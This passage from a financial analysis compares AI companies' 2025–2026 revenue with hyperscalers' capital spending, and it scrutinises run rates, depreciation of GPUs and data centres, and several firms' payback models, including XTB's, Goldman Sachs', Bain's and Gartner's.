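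Dubach connects all four totals with a series of subtractions. The last one subtracts about $26 billion of sales outside the United States and outside generative AI from the $63.2 billion floor, which leaves Menlo's $37 billion. Dubach concedes that some of this agreement is luck. Luck probably explains most of it, because the floor excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, while Menlo's respondents would have included what they paid both companies.

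XTB's range is far below IDC's and Gartner's totals and at least twice Menlo's. Only the sum of vendors' run rates is close to it, so "revenue from AI products" most likely means AI vendors' sales to businesses and consumers worldwide.

### Run rates and the revenue of a whole year

When a company is growing quickly, its spring run rate tends to understate that year's revenue, and its December run rate tends to overstate it. Anthropic is an extreme example, with a run rate that rose from about $1 billion in January 2025 to about $9 billion in December, according to Dubach.

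Those run rates correspond to monthly sales of $83 million in January and $750 million in December. At a constant growth rate, sales would have risen 22% a month and totaled $3.8 billion for the year. Anthropic booked more, $4.585 billion according to Rijo, because more of its growth came early in the year than it would have at a constant rate. Even so, the December run rate was about twice the year's revenue.

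OpenAI grew more slowly and had a smaller gap between run rate and revenue. Its run rate at the end of 2025 was $21.4 billion, about 1.6 times its audited revenue of $13.07 billion. The two companies' year-end run rates total $30.4 billion, while their booked revenue for 2025 was $17.7 billion.

A spring run rate, by contrast, understates revenue for 2026. Anthropic's $19 billion run rate would have matched its revenue over the next twelve months only if it had stopped growing. It booked $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, with $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. If XTB's "projected" revenue for 2026 was a sum of spring run rates, it allowed for almost no growth during the rest of the year.

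### Does the range now look low?

The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI alone will probably exceed XTB's lower figure in 2026. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Lower prices and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic's revenue for the year would be $50 billion if it didn't grow in the fourth quarter and $58 billion if it grew another 47%.

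OpenAI's revenue is harder to estimate because most of its public figures for 2026 are run rates. If its run rate rose steadily from $21.4 billion in December to $25 billion in February, then steadily to $50 billion in September, and stayed flat afterwards, revenue for the year would be about $39 billion. The real figure is probably lower, since growth seems to have come late. In early September, Axios reported only that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualised revenue. A range of $35–39 billion seems reasonable.

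In October OpenAI expected to reach a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026). That would have required 40% growth in three months. Even steady progress towards it would add only about $2–3 billion to 2026 revenue, because so little of the year was left.

The AI revenue figures for Microsoft ($37 billion) and AWS ($15 billion) date from the spring and are almost certainly too low for the autumn. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft booked $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September. That is $40 billion a year from one customer, more than Microsoft's entire AI run rate in the spring. If OpenAI still accounted for 70% of the total, Microsoft's AI run rate would be about $57 billion. AWS's figure looks dated too, because Amazon's custom chip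 business had passed a run rate of $20 billion by April, according to Dubach, although not all of those chips are necessarily for AI.

The next table estimates what customers will pay for AI in 2026. It leaves out OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and, to be cautious, the $9 billion for server makers and CoreWeave. It holds the remaining companies, except OpenAI and Anthropic, at their spring levels. For AWS, it keeps Dubach's $7 billion deduction as a rough allowance for Anthropic's computing bills.

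| AI revenue in calendar 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50–58 |
| OpenAI | 35–39 |
| Microsoft, from customers other than OpenAI | 11 |
| AWS, after the deduction for Anthropic | 8 |
| Other companies with disclosures or estimates | 28 |
| **Subtotal** | **132–144** |
| Google Cloud, Meta, Oracle and others that give no figure | 15–25 |
| **Total** | **147–169** |

The total is close to or above XTB's upper figure, and it is conservative because it assumes no growth outside the two AI developers. Dubach notes that Microsoft and AWS were reporting AI growth of 100–170% a year at the May cutoff. Revenue in 2026 is therefore more likely than not to exceed $150 billion, and $80 billion now looks far too low for AI sales as a whole.

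The $80 billion figure is defensible only if it counts just the hyperscalers' own AI sales. Adding $57 billion for Microsoft to the spring figures for AWS and Google Cloud gives a run rate of $82–87 billion, and nearly half of that comes from OpenAI.

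## What the ratio of spending to revenue can and cannot show

XTB's figures give a coverage ratio, meaning a year's AI revenue divided by the same year's capex, of 10.5% to 19.7%. The servers and buildings the companies buy in 2026 should earn money for years, and most of their 2026 revenue comes from equipment they bought earlier, so the ratio does not show that they get back only 10 to 20 cents of each dollar they spend. The ratio also depends on when a company buys equipment. For example, the invented company Larch Hosting has the same customers and sales two years in a row. Its ratio is 111% in the first year, when it buys servers, but cannot be calculated in the second, when its capex is zero.

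### Adjusting the ratio

One adjustment is to count only the capex for AI, perhaps $570 billion of the $760 billion. Another is to compare revenue with earlier capex. In its spring 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon says AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. Amazon expects much of its 2026 capex to bring in revenue in 2027 and 2028. Dubach assumes a delay of 18 to 24 months. The table applies both adjustments to XTB's revenue range, using the yearly capex in Vanguard's chart for the earlier spending.

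| XTB's 2026 revenue divided by | Capex, $ billion | Ratio at $80 billion | Ratio at $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capex in 2026 | 760 | 10.5% | 19.7% |
| AI capex in 2026, at a 75% share | 570 | 14% | 26% |
| Capex 18 months earlier (average of 2024 and 2025) | 329 | 24% | 46% |
| Capex 24 months earlier (2024) | 241 | 33% | 62% |

The two adjustments can be combined. If ordinary business still needed $155 billion of capex in 2024, as it did before the boom, only $86 billion of that year's capex was for AI, and XTB's revenue range is 93–174% of that amount. The same revenue estimate can therefore give a coverage ratio of 10% or one well above 100%.

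The lagged ratio is too generous because it credits 2024's equipment with revenue that also came from older and newer machines. It also covers a much smaller investment than the one investors are worried about. For revenue in 2028 to cover the same share of 2026's capex, it would have to be 3.2 times its 2026 level, which means growth of about 78% a year. Dubach thinks the best-documented part of AI revenue, $63.2 billion in the spring, could reach $250 billion by 2028, which would be 33% of XTB's spending figure. That requires growth of about 73% a year. Microsoft and AWS were reporting faster growth in the spring, but this rate would have to last for two and a half years.

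None of these ratios includes running costs or profit. Google Cloud had $30.7 billion of revenue and $11.1 billion of operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its profit margin rose to 36%, from about 24% a year earlier. Yet its revenue was 60% of Alphabet's capex for the quarter, so a business can be very profitable even when its revenue is well below capex. The comparison is rough, since Alphabet's capex also supports search and Google Cloud sells many things besides AI. Most of the depreciation counted in the profit is also on earlier, smaller purchases, so the margin will come under more pressure as depreciation on equipment bought in 2026 is added.

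### The yearly cost of $760 billion

Yearly depreciation is a fairer figure to compare with a year's revenue. Alphabet said on its October earnings call, which Fitzgerald quotes, that the useful life is about six years for servers and networking equipment and 7 to 40 years for data centres. If all five companies split their spending as Alphabet did in the third quarter, $494 billion of the $760 billion would go on servers and networking equipment and $266 billion on data centres. The table assumes that the data centres last 20 years.

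| Assumed life of servers | Servers, $ billion a year | Data centres, $ billion a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 82 | 13 | 96 |
| Five years | 99 | 13 | 112 |
| Three years | 165 | 13 | 178 |

The life of the buildings affects the total less. With six-year servers, the total would be $89 billion if the data centres lasted 40 years and $120 billion if they lasted seven. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* estimates $115–140 billion a year on $690 billion of capex, which is higher because it spreads the cost of the buildings over the same short period as the servers.

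The yearly cost of $96 billion covers only the 2026 purchases. It falls within XTB's revenue range, which makes the gap look much less alarming, but on the same assumptions the $657 billion the companies spent in 2024 and 2025 adds about $83 billion a year. 李's Chinese-language article *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (June 2026) put the combined depreciation of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $116 billion a year, nearly double the level two years before. The 2026 purchases alone could almost double it again.

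If the companies spent $760 billion every year, their annual depreciation would reach about $574 billion in the sixth year and $760 billion in the twentieth. XTB's coverage ratio would then be a fair test, and a ratio of 20% would be disastrous. The ratio is misleading for a one-off burst of building but becomes more relevant the longer the spending lasts. Analysts expect spending of more than $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

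Depreciation also leaves out power, staff and the cost of capital, which covers interest and the return that shareholders expect. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) estimates that power and data-centre space cost about $0.40 per hour of GPU use. For an H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies bought in 2023, that is about $2,450 a year at 70% use, on top of $6,667 of depreciation. At the same ratio, power and space would add about $30 billion to the $82 billion for servers, though some of that is for buildings already counted in the $96 billion. Dubach suggests a 10% cost of capital, which on $760 billion is $76 billion in the first year and falls as the equipment ages. Depreciation, power, space and capital together come to roughly $200 billion before salaries.

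### How long chips earn money

If servers last three years instead of six, the yearly cost rises by $82 billion, which is more than XTB's lower revenue figure. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks the companies assume their servers will last too long. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that this will inflate Oracle's profit by 26.9%. Burry assumes lifespans of two to three years instead of four to six, according to the National Law Review. Friedman reaches a similar total by assuming that about $600 billion of GPUs will last three years.

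Spending has since grown so much that Burry's figure is probably too low if he is right about useful lives. If the $494 billion of servers bought in 2026 enter service in the middle of the year on average, shortening their lives from six years to three would add about $206 billion of depreciation by the end of 2028 on those servers alone. The shorter life would only move the depreciation earlier. A company would charge $494 billion in total either way, finishing in 2029 if it used three years and in 2032 if it used six.

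Amazon and Meta buy similar equipment, but in January 2025 they changed their estimates of how long it will last in opposite directions, so the companies' accounts can't settle the question. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation for 2025 at $1.4 billion. Amazon had expected the change to lower its operating income by $0.7 billion (Usvyatsky, 2025, *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings*). Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which Hudson Labs reports cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion. Microsoft has used a range of two to six years since fiscal 2023.

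#### Do old chips still make money?

The chips physically last longer than six years. Zeoli notes that Google and Microsoft kept older Nvidia models in their clouds for seven to nine years. One American computing centre replaced 0.36% of its A100s (the model before the H100) and 0.82% of its H100s a year. Those rates are based on only six replacements, but they are far below what a three-year physical life would imply. Nvidia has similarly told critics that customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because of how long they have seen them last.

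Chris Brightman, chief executive of the investment firm Research Affiliates, is more concerned with whether old chips remain profitable. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports his calculation that an H100 chip earned $36,000 in its second year but loses over $4,400 in its fourth, after operating costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so running old ones is a poor use of scarce power.

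An H100 does much better in Zeoli's figures. Zeoli assumes that the chip cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and earned market rents. After running costs, it brings in $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second, $14,700 in its third and about $12,000 in each of the next three. With the chip depreciated over six years, it still makes a profit of $5,300 in its fourth year, before the cost of capital.

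Much of this disagreement may arise because each author looked at rents at a different time. The rent on a one-year H100 contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. On Zeoli's assumptions, a chip rented at $1.70 would make only $1,300 in its fourth year, and deducting a 10% return on the original $40,000 would leave a loss of about $2,700. At $2.35, the chip would still make money after the same deduction. Brightman's conclusion was reasonable when rents were lowest but doesn't fit 2026 prices.

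Rents continued to rise into the autumn. IntuitionLabs found that AWS raised the price of its prepaid H100 capacity from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October, while the price at Runpod, a smaller provider, went from $3.29 to $3.99. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares median prices in October 2024 and November 2026. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020–2023, including the A100 and H100, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips. It fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for chips from before 2020. The providers and models in each median change over time, so the comparisons are rough, but the price of a chip generation would not rise if those chips became worthless after three years.

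The venture capitalist Tunguz took the widening gap between rents for Nvidia's B200 chip and the older H200 as a warning sign that older chips were losing value. But in a shortage, the gap can widen while both rents rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that demand for older chips held up in spring 2026 because, although many large models run best on the newest systems, H100s can still be the cheapest way to train a model.

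This evidence comes from a shortage, which weakens it. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and the price fell by almost four-fifths in a little over two years, before demand outran supply again. Dubach quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, saying of the H100's generation that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once its successor was available. Huang was promoting the successor, and the rents of 2026 have proved him wrong, but his claim could come true if the companies build too much. High rents show that six years is a reasonable life for a chip while computing power is scarce, but they can't show what a chip from 2026 will earn in 2031.

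#### Why write-downs come late

A write-down would be the clearest sign that a company had overestimated the value of its equipment, but accounting rules delay it. Rajgopal, an accounting professor, explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that an American company writes equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment, without discounting later payments, is less than its book value. The company usually applies this test to groups of assets, so strong earnings from new chips can hide weak earnings from old ones.

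After three years of six-year depreciation, Zeoli's H100 has a book value of $20,000. Ignoring resale value, it would pass the test at any rent above about $1.49 an hour, 37% below the $2.35 contract price. Its owner could therefore earn a poor return for years without a write-down. Amazon's largest charge of this kind, $920 million of extra depreciation in late 2024, came from its decision to retire some servers and networking equipment early.

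Rajgopal also separates the accounting question from whether the investment pays off. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. That supports a longer useful life, but a chip can work for six years and still earn less than its owner could have made by investing the money elsewhere. Most of the spending is unlikely to be replacement. Brightman estimates that only about a third of it adds capacity, but Vanguard's chart shows that hyperscalers spent $154 billion in 2023, and replacing everything they bought that year would take only about a fifth of XTB's $760 billion.

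Zeoli's strongest criticism is of charging equal depreciation each year, rather than of assuming a six-year lifespan. Half of the H100's cash arrives in its first two years, but the company records only a third of the depreciation by then, so a fleet of mostly new chips looks unusually profitable. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 29% of the cash from a fleet that grows 75% a year and 40% of the cash from one that has stopped growing. When growth ends, the margin falls by about ten points even if every chip keeps working, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the cloud divisions' current profits.

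### Telecoms, railways and the cloud

Dubach puts the coverage ratio of the 1990s telecoms boom at roughly 28% at its peak, higher than anything in XTB's range. Dubach gives no source for this and doesn't say which companies or sales it includes. It implies capex of 3.5 times revenue, which can't be true of the whole industry, since the established telephone companies were collecting monthly bills from most American households. It might be true of the new networks and the revenue they brought in. In that case the fair comparison is with AI-only capex of $570 billion, and the $147–169 billion that customers will probably pay for AI in 2026 is 26–30% of that. Dubach's spring figures put AI's ratio well below the telecoms ratio, but that gap has probably closed.

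AI spending is now on a similar scale to the telecoms boom. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) put AI capex at 0.8% of GDP, compared with peaks of 1.5% or more in earlier technology booms, and calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecoms peak. Analysts expected $527 billion at the time. By October 2026, guidance from four companies alone was $720–740 billion.

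Telecoms companies built networks for traffic that did not exist. WorldCom, one of the largest, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days when it was doubling about once a year, and by 2001 only 5% of the installed fibre was in use, according to Dubach. AI companies have no such glut so far. Amazon told shareholders that AWS was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it, and the rise in rents for old chips is independent evidence of demand. But a glut of AI capacity could be more expensive, because a GPU left idle for a decade would be nearly worthless, whereas the fibre was eventually used after a decade and several dozen bankruptcies.

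The same problem limits the railway comparison. XTB points out that investors paid for nineteenth-century railways before anyone knew which companies would survive, and that the tracks outlasted many of their builders. This is a useful warning that a technology can succeed while its investors lose money. But Brightman notes that owners depreciated rail track over 40 to 45 years. If servers lasted that long, annual depreciation on the $494 billion would be $11–12 billion instead of $82 billion. After an AI bust, the lasting assets would be mainly the data-centre buildings and their power connections, but data centres account for only about a third of the spending.

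Cloud computing between 2010 and 2018, XTB's hopeful precedent, has the most similar business model, because some of the same companies were buying servers ahead of demand and renting them out. Amazon says AWS's growth reduced its free cash flow, and that a senior leader asked at a 2014 planning meeting why the company was in that business at all. Amazon also says AWS had a revenue run rate of $58 million three years after its launch, while AWS's AI services had one of over $15 billion three years into the AI boom.

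That comparison leaves out how much more the companies are spending now. Hyperscalers' total capex was only $97 billion in 2020, after a decade of cloud growth, and in 2026 it is about eight times as much. XTB also chose cloud computing as a precedent knowing that it had worked. Ordinary cloud servers lasted longer than their owners had assumed, so Microsoft raised its estimate of their useful life from four years to six in fiscal 2023. Amazon shortened its own estimate in 2025 because of AI, which suggests that the new equipment may not last as long.

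## How much revenue would repay the spending

To earn back what it spends on equipment, a company needs enough revenue each year to cover part of the purchase price, a return on the money tied up, and the cost of running the machines. One formula combines these costs:

Required yearly revenue = (capex ÷ useful life + capex × cost of capital) ÷ gross margin before depreciation

Gross margin before depreciation is the share of revenue left after power, staff and other running costs. If a hypothetical company, Larch Hosting, spends $40 million of its $100 million revenue on these costs, its margin is 60%.

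*The 12x Bet on AI* (Tunguz, 2026) estimates the revenue needed to repay $431 billion of AI capex, which is 75% of the $575 billion it expected hyperscalers to spend in 2026. Over a five-year life, depreciation is $86 billion a year, and borrowing costs of 5% add $22 billion. At a 60% margin, covering the total of $108 billion would take $180 billion of revenue a year. Tunguz put AI revenue at $35 billion in March, so it would have to grow about fivefold.

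For XTB's spending figure of $760 billion, the same assumptions give $152 billion of depreciation and $38 billion of borrowing costs. Repaying the spending would require revenue of $317 billion a year for five years, about twice the $147–169 billion that customers will probably pay for AI in 2026.

That revenue would pay only for equipment bought in 2026. Repaying the $657 billion that hyperscalers spent in 2024 and 2025 would take another $274 billion a year, for a total of about $590 billion a year. If 75% of the spending was for AI, the AI share of that total is about $440 billion.

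Tunguz slightly overstates the amount needed because he calculates interest on the full purchase price every year. A company that repaid a loan in equal yearly instalments would need $293 billion a year instead of $317 billion. But 5% is a lender's rate, and shareholders expect a higher return because they take more risk, so $317 billion is close to a break-even figure.

### Which assumptions matter most

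The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at Tunguz's values.

| Assumption | Required revenue, $ billion a year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **$760 billion, five years, 5%, 60% margin** | **317** | |
| Useful life of three years | 486 | +53% |
| Useful life of six years | 274 | −13% |
| Five years for servers, 20 for data centres | 250 | −21% |
| Cost of capital of 10% | 380 | +20% |
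| Cost of capital of 15% | 443 | +40% |
| Margin of 50% | 380 | +20% |
| Margin of 70% | 271 | −14% |
| AI capex only, $570 billion | 238 | −25% |

Useful life has the largest effect on the required revenue, mainly because estimates of it differ so much. If each input changes by 10%, the margin matters slightly more. A 10% lower margin raises the required revenue by 11%, compared with 9% for a 10% shorter life and only 2% for a 10% higher cost of capital.

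Errors in these assumptions can also compound. Repaying the $760 billion would require revenue of $659 billion a year with a three-year life, a 10% cost of capital and a 50% margin. With a six-year life, a 5% cost of capital and a 70% margin, the figure falls to $235 billion, so two careful analysts could reach estimates that differ by a factor of almost three.

### One year's spending or several

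The best-known series of estimates comes from the venture capitalist David Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*. Cahn put the required revenue at $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. He takes Nvidia's expected annualised data-centre sales for the fourth quarter, doubles them to include the buildings and the rest of the data centre, and doubles the result so that the cloud company and the AI developer together keep a 50% margin. The July figure implies Nvidia sales of about $375 billion a year. Most forecasts put hyperscalers' 2026 capex at roughly $750 billion, and doubling that also gives $1.5 trillion.

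The $1.5 trillion is the total revenue that one year's equipment has to bring in over its whole life. Cahn doesn't specify how long that is, but over five years it would come to $300 billion a year, close to the $317 billion from Tunguz's method. For all the equipment bought since ChatGPT's launch, Cahn puts the required revenue at roughly $3 trillion.

Cahn expects the Nvidia method's estimates to become too low, because the method leaves out chips from other designers and the rising price of memory. Cahn also sees a clearer way to earn the money back than in 2023, when OpenAI accounted for most AI revenue. Anthropic's run rate was rumoured to be $60 billion by July. That rumour was reasonable, since Anthropic later booked $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion.

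JPMorgan's figure is harder to reconcile with the formula. The bank's asset-management arm writes that a 10% return on "current AI investments" could require $650 billion of revenue a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. But OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend, says $650 billion in annual revenue* applies the 10% return to everything the industry will invest through 2030. JPMorgan raised its estimate of that investment from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion in June, according to Fortune (2026).

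On the longer horizon, $650 billion a year is far too little. Five years of it would total $3.25 trillion, less than the $5.1 trillion purchase price, and a 10% return on that price would take $510 billion of each year's revenue before depreciation or electricity. The figure could work if the revenue continued for decades without much replacement spending, but servers don't last that long. If they last five years and the margin is 60%, $650 billion a year earns a 10% return on about $1.3 trillion. That is much closer to Goldman Sachs's estimate of $1.8 trillion in cumulative AI investment from 2022 to the end of 2026, so "current" investments is the more plausible reading.

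### How Goldman Sachs arrives at $1.42 trillion

Goldman Sachs calculates that six companies (the usual five hyperscalers and SpaceX) need $1.42 trillion of revenue to earn a 15% return on the $1.73 trillion they will spend on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？* (张) explains that this revenue is the total for 2028 through 2030. *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* (赵) shows more of the calculation, including the required revenue of $465–476 billion per year.

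Goldman assigns 70% of the spending to servers, chips and networks that last five years, and 30% to land and buildings that last 15. Depreciation is then $276 billion a year. The 15% return requires $129.5 billion of annual profit after tax, or about $164 billion before tax. Each gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $42 billion to build and $836 million a year to run, so the $1.73 trillion buys about 41 gigawatts, which cost $34 billion a year to run. Depreciation, running costs and pre-tax profit add up to $474 billion a year.

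Two of Goldman's assumptions lower the revenue required. The first is that the 15% return is calculated on one year's average spending, $863 billion, instead of the full $1.73 trillion. On the full amount, a profit of $129.5 billion is a return of only 7.5%. The smaller base is partly justified because the equipment will have lost much of its book value by 2028–30, but a company that wanted 15% on everything it spent would need about twice the profit. That would require roughly $1.9 trillion in revenue over the three years, which is also the top of Goldman's range, where the return is 30% on the smaller base.

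The other assumption is that running costs are only 7% of revenue, which leaves a margin before depreciation of 93%, compared with Tunguz's 60%. Goldman includes the power and labour needed to operate a data centre, but a cloud company also pays salespeople and engineers, and an AI developer has to train new models. At a 60% margin, the same depreciation and profit would require $733 billion a year in revenue.

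In a separate Goldman note, Ryan Hammond estimates that the largest American AI infrastructure companies need about $300 billion of yearly AI revenue to break even, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). This is much less than the first note's figure, but the two roughly agree if the first model assumes a return of zero. With that assumption, the model requires about $920 billion over three years, or $307 billion a year.

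#### Are these targets realistic?

Goldman thinks the companies' current returns are almost certainly above 15%, and it cites their backlog, which is contracted revenue for services not yet delivered, as a reason for optimism. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had a combined backlog of $1.69 trillion in mid-2026. Their share of the spending requires about $1 trillion of revenue in 2028–30, or 59% of that backlog. The figure is 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet.

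The comparison is encouraging but rough. Some of the backlog is unrelated to the cloud, and customers will use some of it before 2028 or on equipment bought in other years. As 赵 points out, a considerable share comes from a few AI developers that need investors' money to pay their bills.

Current prices are stronger evidence of whether the companies can meet Goldman's target, which works out to $11.6 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt. Morgan Stanley, whose figures 赵 also gives, assumes $22.9 billion for a company that rents out GPUs and $30.4 billion for one that sells access to AI models. It estimates returns of about 31% on GPU rental and 25–46% on model access, depending on who owns the equipment. Rents could fall a long way from these levels before the companies missed Goldman's target, but in a glut they might fall that far.

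### The much larger totals from Bain and Gartner

The consultancy Bain estimates that repaying the spending would require $6 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2031. It expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by then and assumes that capital spending should be about 25% of revenue, so the required revenue is four times the spending. *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Bain expects at most $1.8 trillion from today's consumer and business markets, so at least $4.2 trillion would have to come from other sources. *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* (Open Magazine) puts the low end of Bain's estimate for those markets at $1.2 trillion.

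Bain hopes that AI in search, autonomous vehicles, robotics and new products such as drugs will fill the gap. Its summary of the report, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), argues that productivity gains alone will not be enough. Bain's David Crawford told Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, "The economics of AI infrastructure demand trillions in new revenue."

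The result depends almost entirely on the 25% ratio, a rule of thumb for how much of its revenue a business can invest. At 50%, the requirement would be $3 trillion. The payback formula, with Tunguz's assumptions, gives an even lower requirement of about $2.5 trillion of revenue in 2031. This assumes that hyperscalers follow the consensus in Vanguard's chart until 2030 and then spend Bain's $1.5 trillion in 2031, for total purchases of $6.1 trillion over the five years ending in 2031. The required revenue is still $0.7–1.3 trillion more than Bain expects from existing markets, which supports a milder version of its conclusion.

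Bain's estimate of the revenue needed has also tripled in a year. In *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), Bain estimated that $2 trillion a year would be needed by 2030 and that revenue would fall $800 billion short, even after counting savings from AI. If Bain used the same 25% ratio of spending to revenue then, it expected yearly spending of about $500 billion by 2030, a level hyperscalers passed in the first nine months of 2026.

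Gartner (2026) calculates that owners of AI data centres need a cumulative $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that the calculation uses $7.5 trillion of worldwide AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030, including nearly $1 trillion in 2026, and that Gartner attributes at most $3.6 trillion of revenue to the data centres. That leaves a shortfall of $4.9 trillion. Gartner warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of their investment by the end of 2030.

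Gartner expects no more than 30% of what customers pay for AI to count towards the underlying investment, because makers of applications and models keep the rest. Hong also gives $4.4 trillion as the total revenue from AI software, services and consumer products by 2030. But 30% of that is only $1.3 trillion, not $3.6 trillion, so the $4.4 trillion is probably revenue in 2030 alone. Cumulative revenue would have to be $12 trillion for 30% of it to equal $3.6 trillion.

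Gartner's end-of-2030 deadline makes the shortfall look worse. Spending is highest just before the deadline, at almost $2 trillion a year, and a server installed then will have had only a few months to earn money. If spending rises steadily to that level and equipment lasts five years, about $4 trillion of the $7.5 trillion will still be on the companies' books at the end of 2030.

Gartner's $8.5 trillion in revenue is only $1 trillion more than the capex, which leaves little for power, staff, interest and a 12% return. Covering only the depreciation and the return due by 2030 would take more than $9 trillion in revenue at a 60% margin. Gartner's total is therefore reasonable, even if its description of what the revenue has to cover is odd. Gartner expects the 12% return no earlier than the end of 2032, so part of the shortfall is a delay rather than a permanent loss.

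### Putting the models on the same basis

Cooter (2026) notes in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* that Bain and Gartner differ slightly in what they cover, and the differences among all six models are larger. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each method to XTB's $760 billion and spreading the revenue over five years.

| Model | Spending it covers | Required return | Revenue it requires | For $760 billion, $ billion a year |
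|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | $431 billion, hyperscalers, 2026 | 5% | $180 billion a year | 317 |
| Cahn | $750 billion, hyperscalers, 2026 | 50% margin | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life | 304 |
| J.P. Morgan | $5.1 trillion, whole industry, through 2030 | 10% | $650 billion a year | 97 |
| Goldman Sachs | $1.73 trillion, six companies, 2026–27 | 15% on half the amount | $1.42 trillion over 2028–30 | 208 |
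| Bain | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | Capex at 25% of revenue | $6 trillion a year | 608 |
| Gartner | $7.5 trillion, whole industry, 2025–30 | 12% | $8.5 trillion through 2030 | Not comparable |

The headline figures range from $180 billion to $8.5 trillion, a factor of 47. The comparable figures range from $208 billion to $608 billion, a factor of three, excluding JPMorgan's, which is less than the $152 billion needed to recover the purchase price. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from how much spending each model covers and whether the revenue is for one year or many. The rest comes mainly from differences in margins and returns.

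The table doesn't show that Goldman calculates the revenue the equipment's owners need, while Cahn calculates what final customers have to pay, including the AI developer's margin. When Anthropic rents servers from Amazon, only part of what its customers pay reaches Amazon. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing in the second quarter. If hyperscalers sold everything through AI developers that spent the same share, customers would have to pay about $430 billion a year for hyperscalers to receive the $208 billion from Goldman's method. Hyperscalers also sell AI directly and use it in their own products, so the true figure is between those two amounts.

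### XTB's $3 trillion and $7 trillion

XTB's own long-run calculation uses $3 trillion of hyperscaler spending on AI by 2030 and as much as $7 trillion of AI revenue "over the coming decade". Szmyd assumes a net profit margin of 50%, so $7 trillion of revenue would yield $3.5 trillion of profit. Szmyd cites no source for any of these figures.

The margin cannot be right, because net profit is calculated after depreciation. If the companies depreciate the whole $3 trillion during the decade, $4 trillion of the revenue is left. US federal tax at 21% reduces that to about $3.2 trillion, or 45% of revenue, before the companies pay for electricity, staff or interest.

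Szmyd may have meant a margin before depreciation. The $3.5 trillion would then have to cover the $3 trillion of equipment, leaving $500 billion over ten years before tax and interest. That very poor return fits Szmyd's conclusion that a meaningful return would take many years, but it is much less than a reader would expect from a 50% net margin.

Starting from XTB's upper figure of $150 billion in 2026, revenue would have to grow 32% a year to reach a cumulative $7 trillion by the end of 2035. Half of that revenue would not total $3 trillion until 2035. By then the servers bought in the 2020s would be worn out or obsolete, and the companies would have spent heavily on replacements, which XTB's $3 trillion does not include.

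The spending figure is also low. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to spend $5.3 trillion on AI and data centres by 2030 (*Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role*, 2026), close to the $5.4 trillion in Vanguard's chart. At that level, $3.5 trillion in revenue would leave the companies $1.8 trillion short of recovering their costs. But the revenue figure may also be too low. Growth of 32% a year is slow for an industry whose two largest developers will probably book about five times as much revenue in 2026 as in 2025.

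### Could revenue grow fast enough?

The consensus forecast for 2026–30 is $5.4 trillion of spending. If 75% of that is for AI and all of the equipment is running in 2030, Tunguz's assumptions require roughly $1.7 trillion of AI revenue that year. That is about eleven times what customers will probably pay for AI in 2026, so revenue would have to grow about 81% a year for four years.

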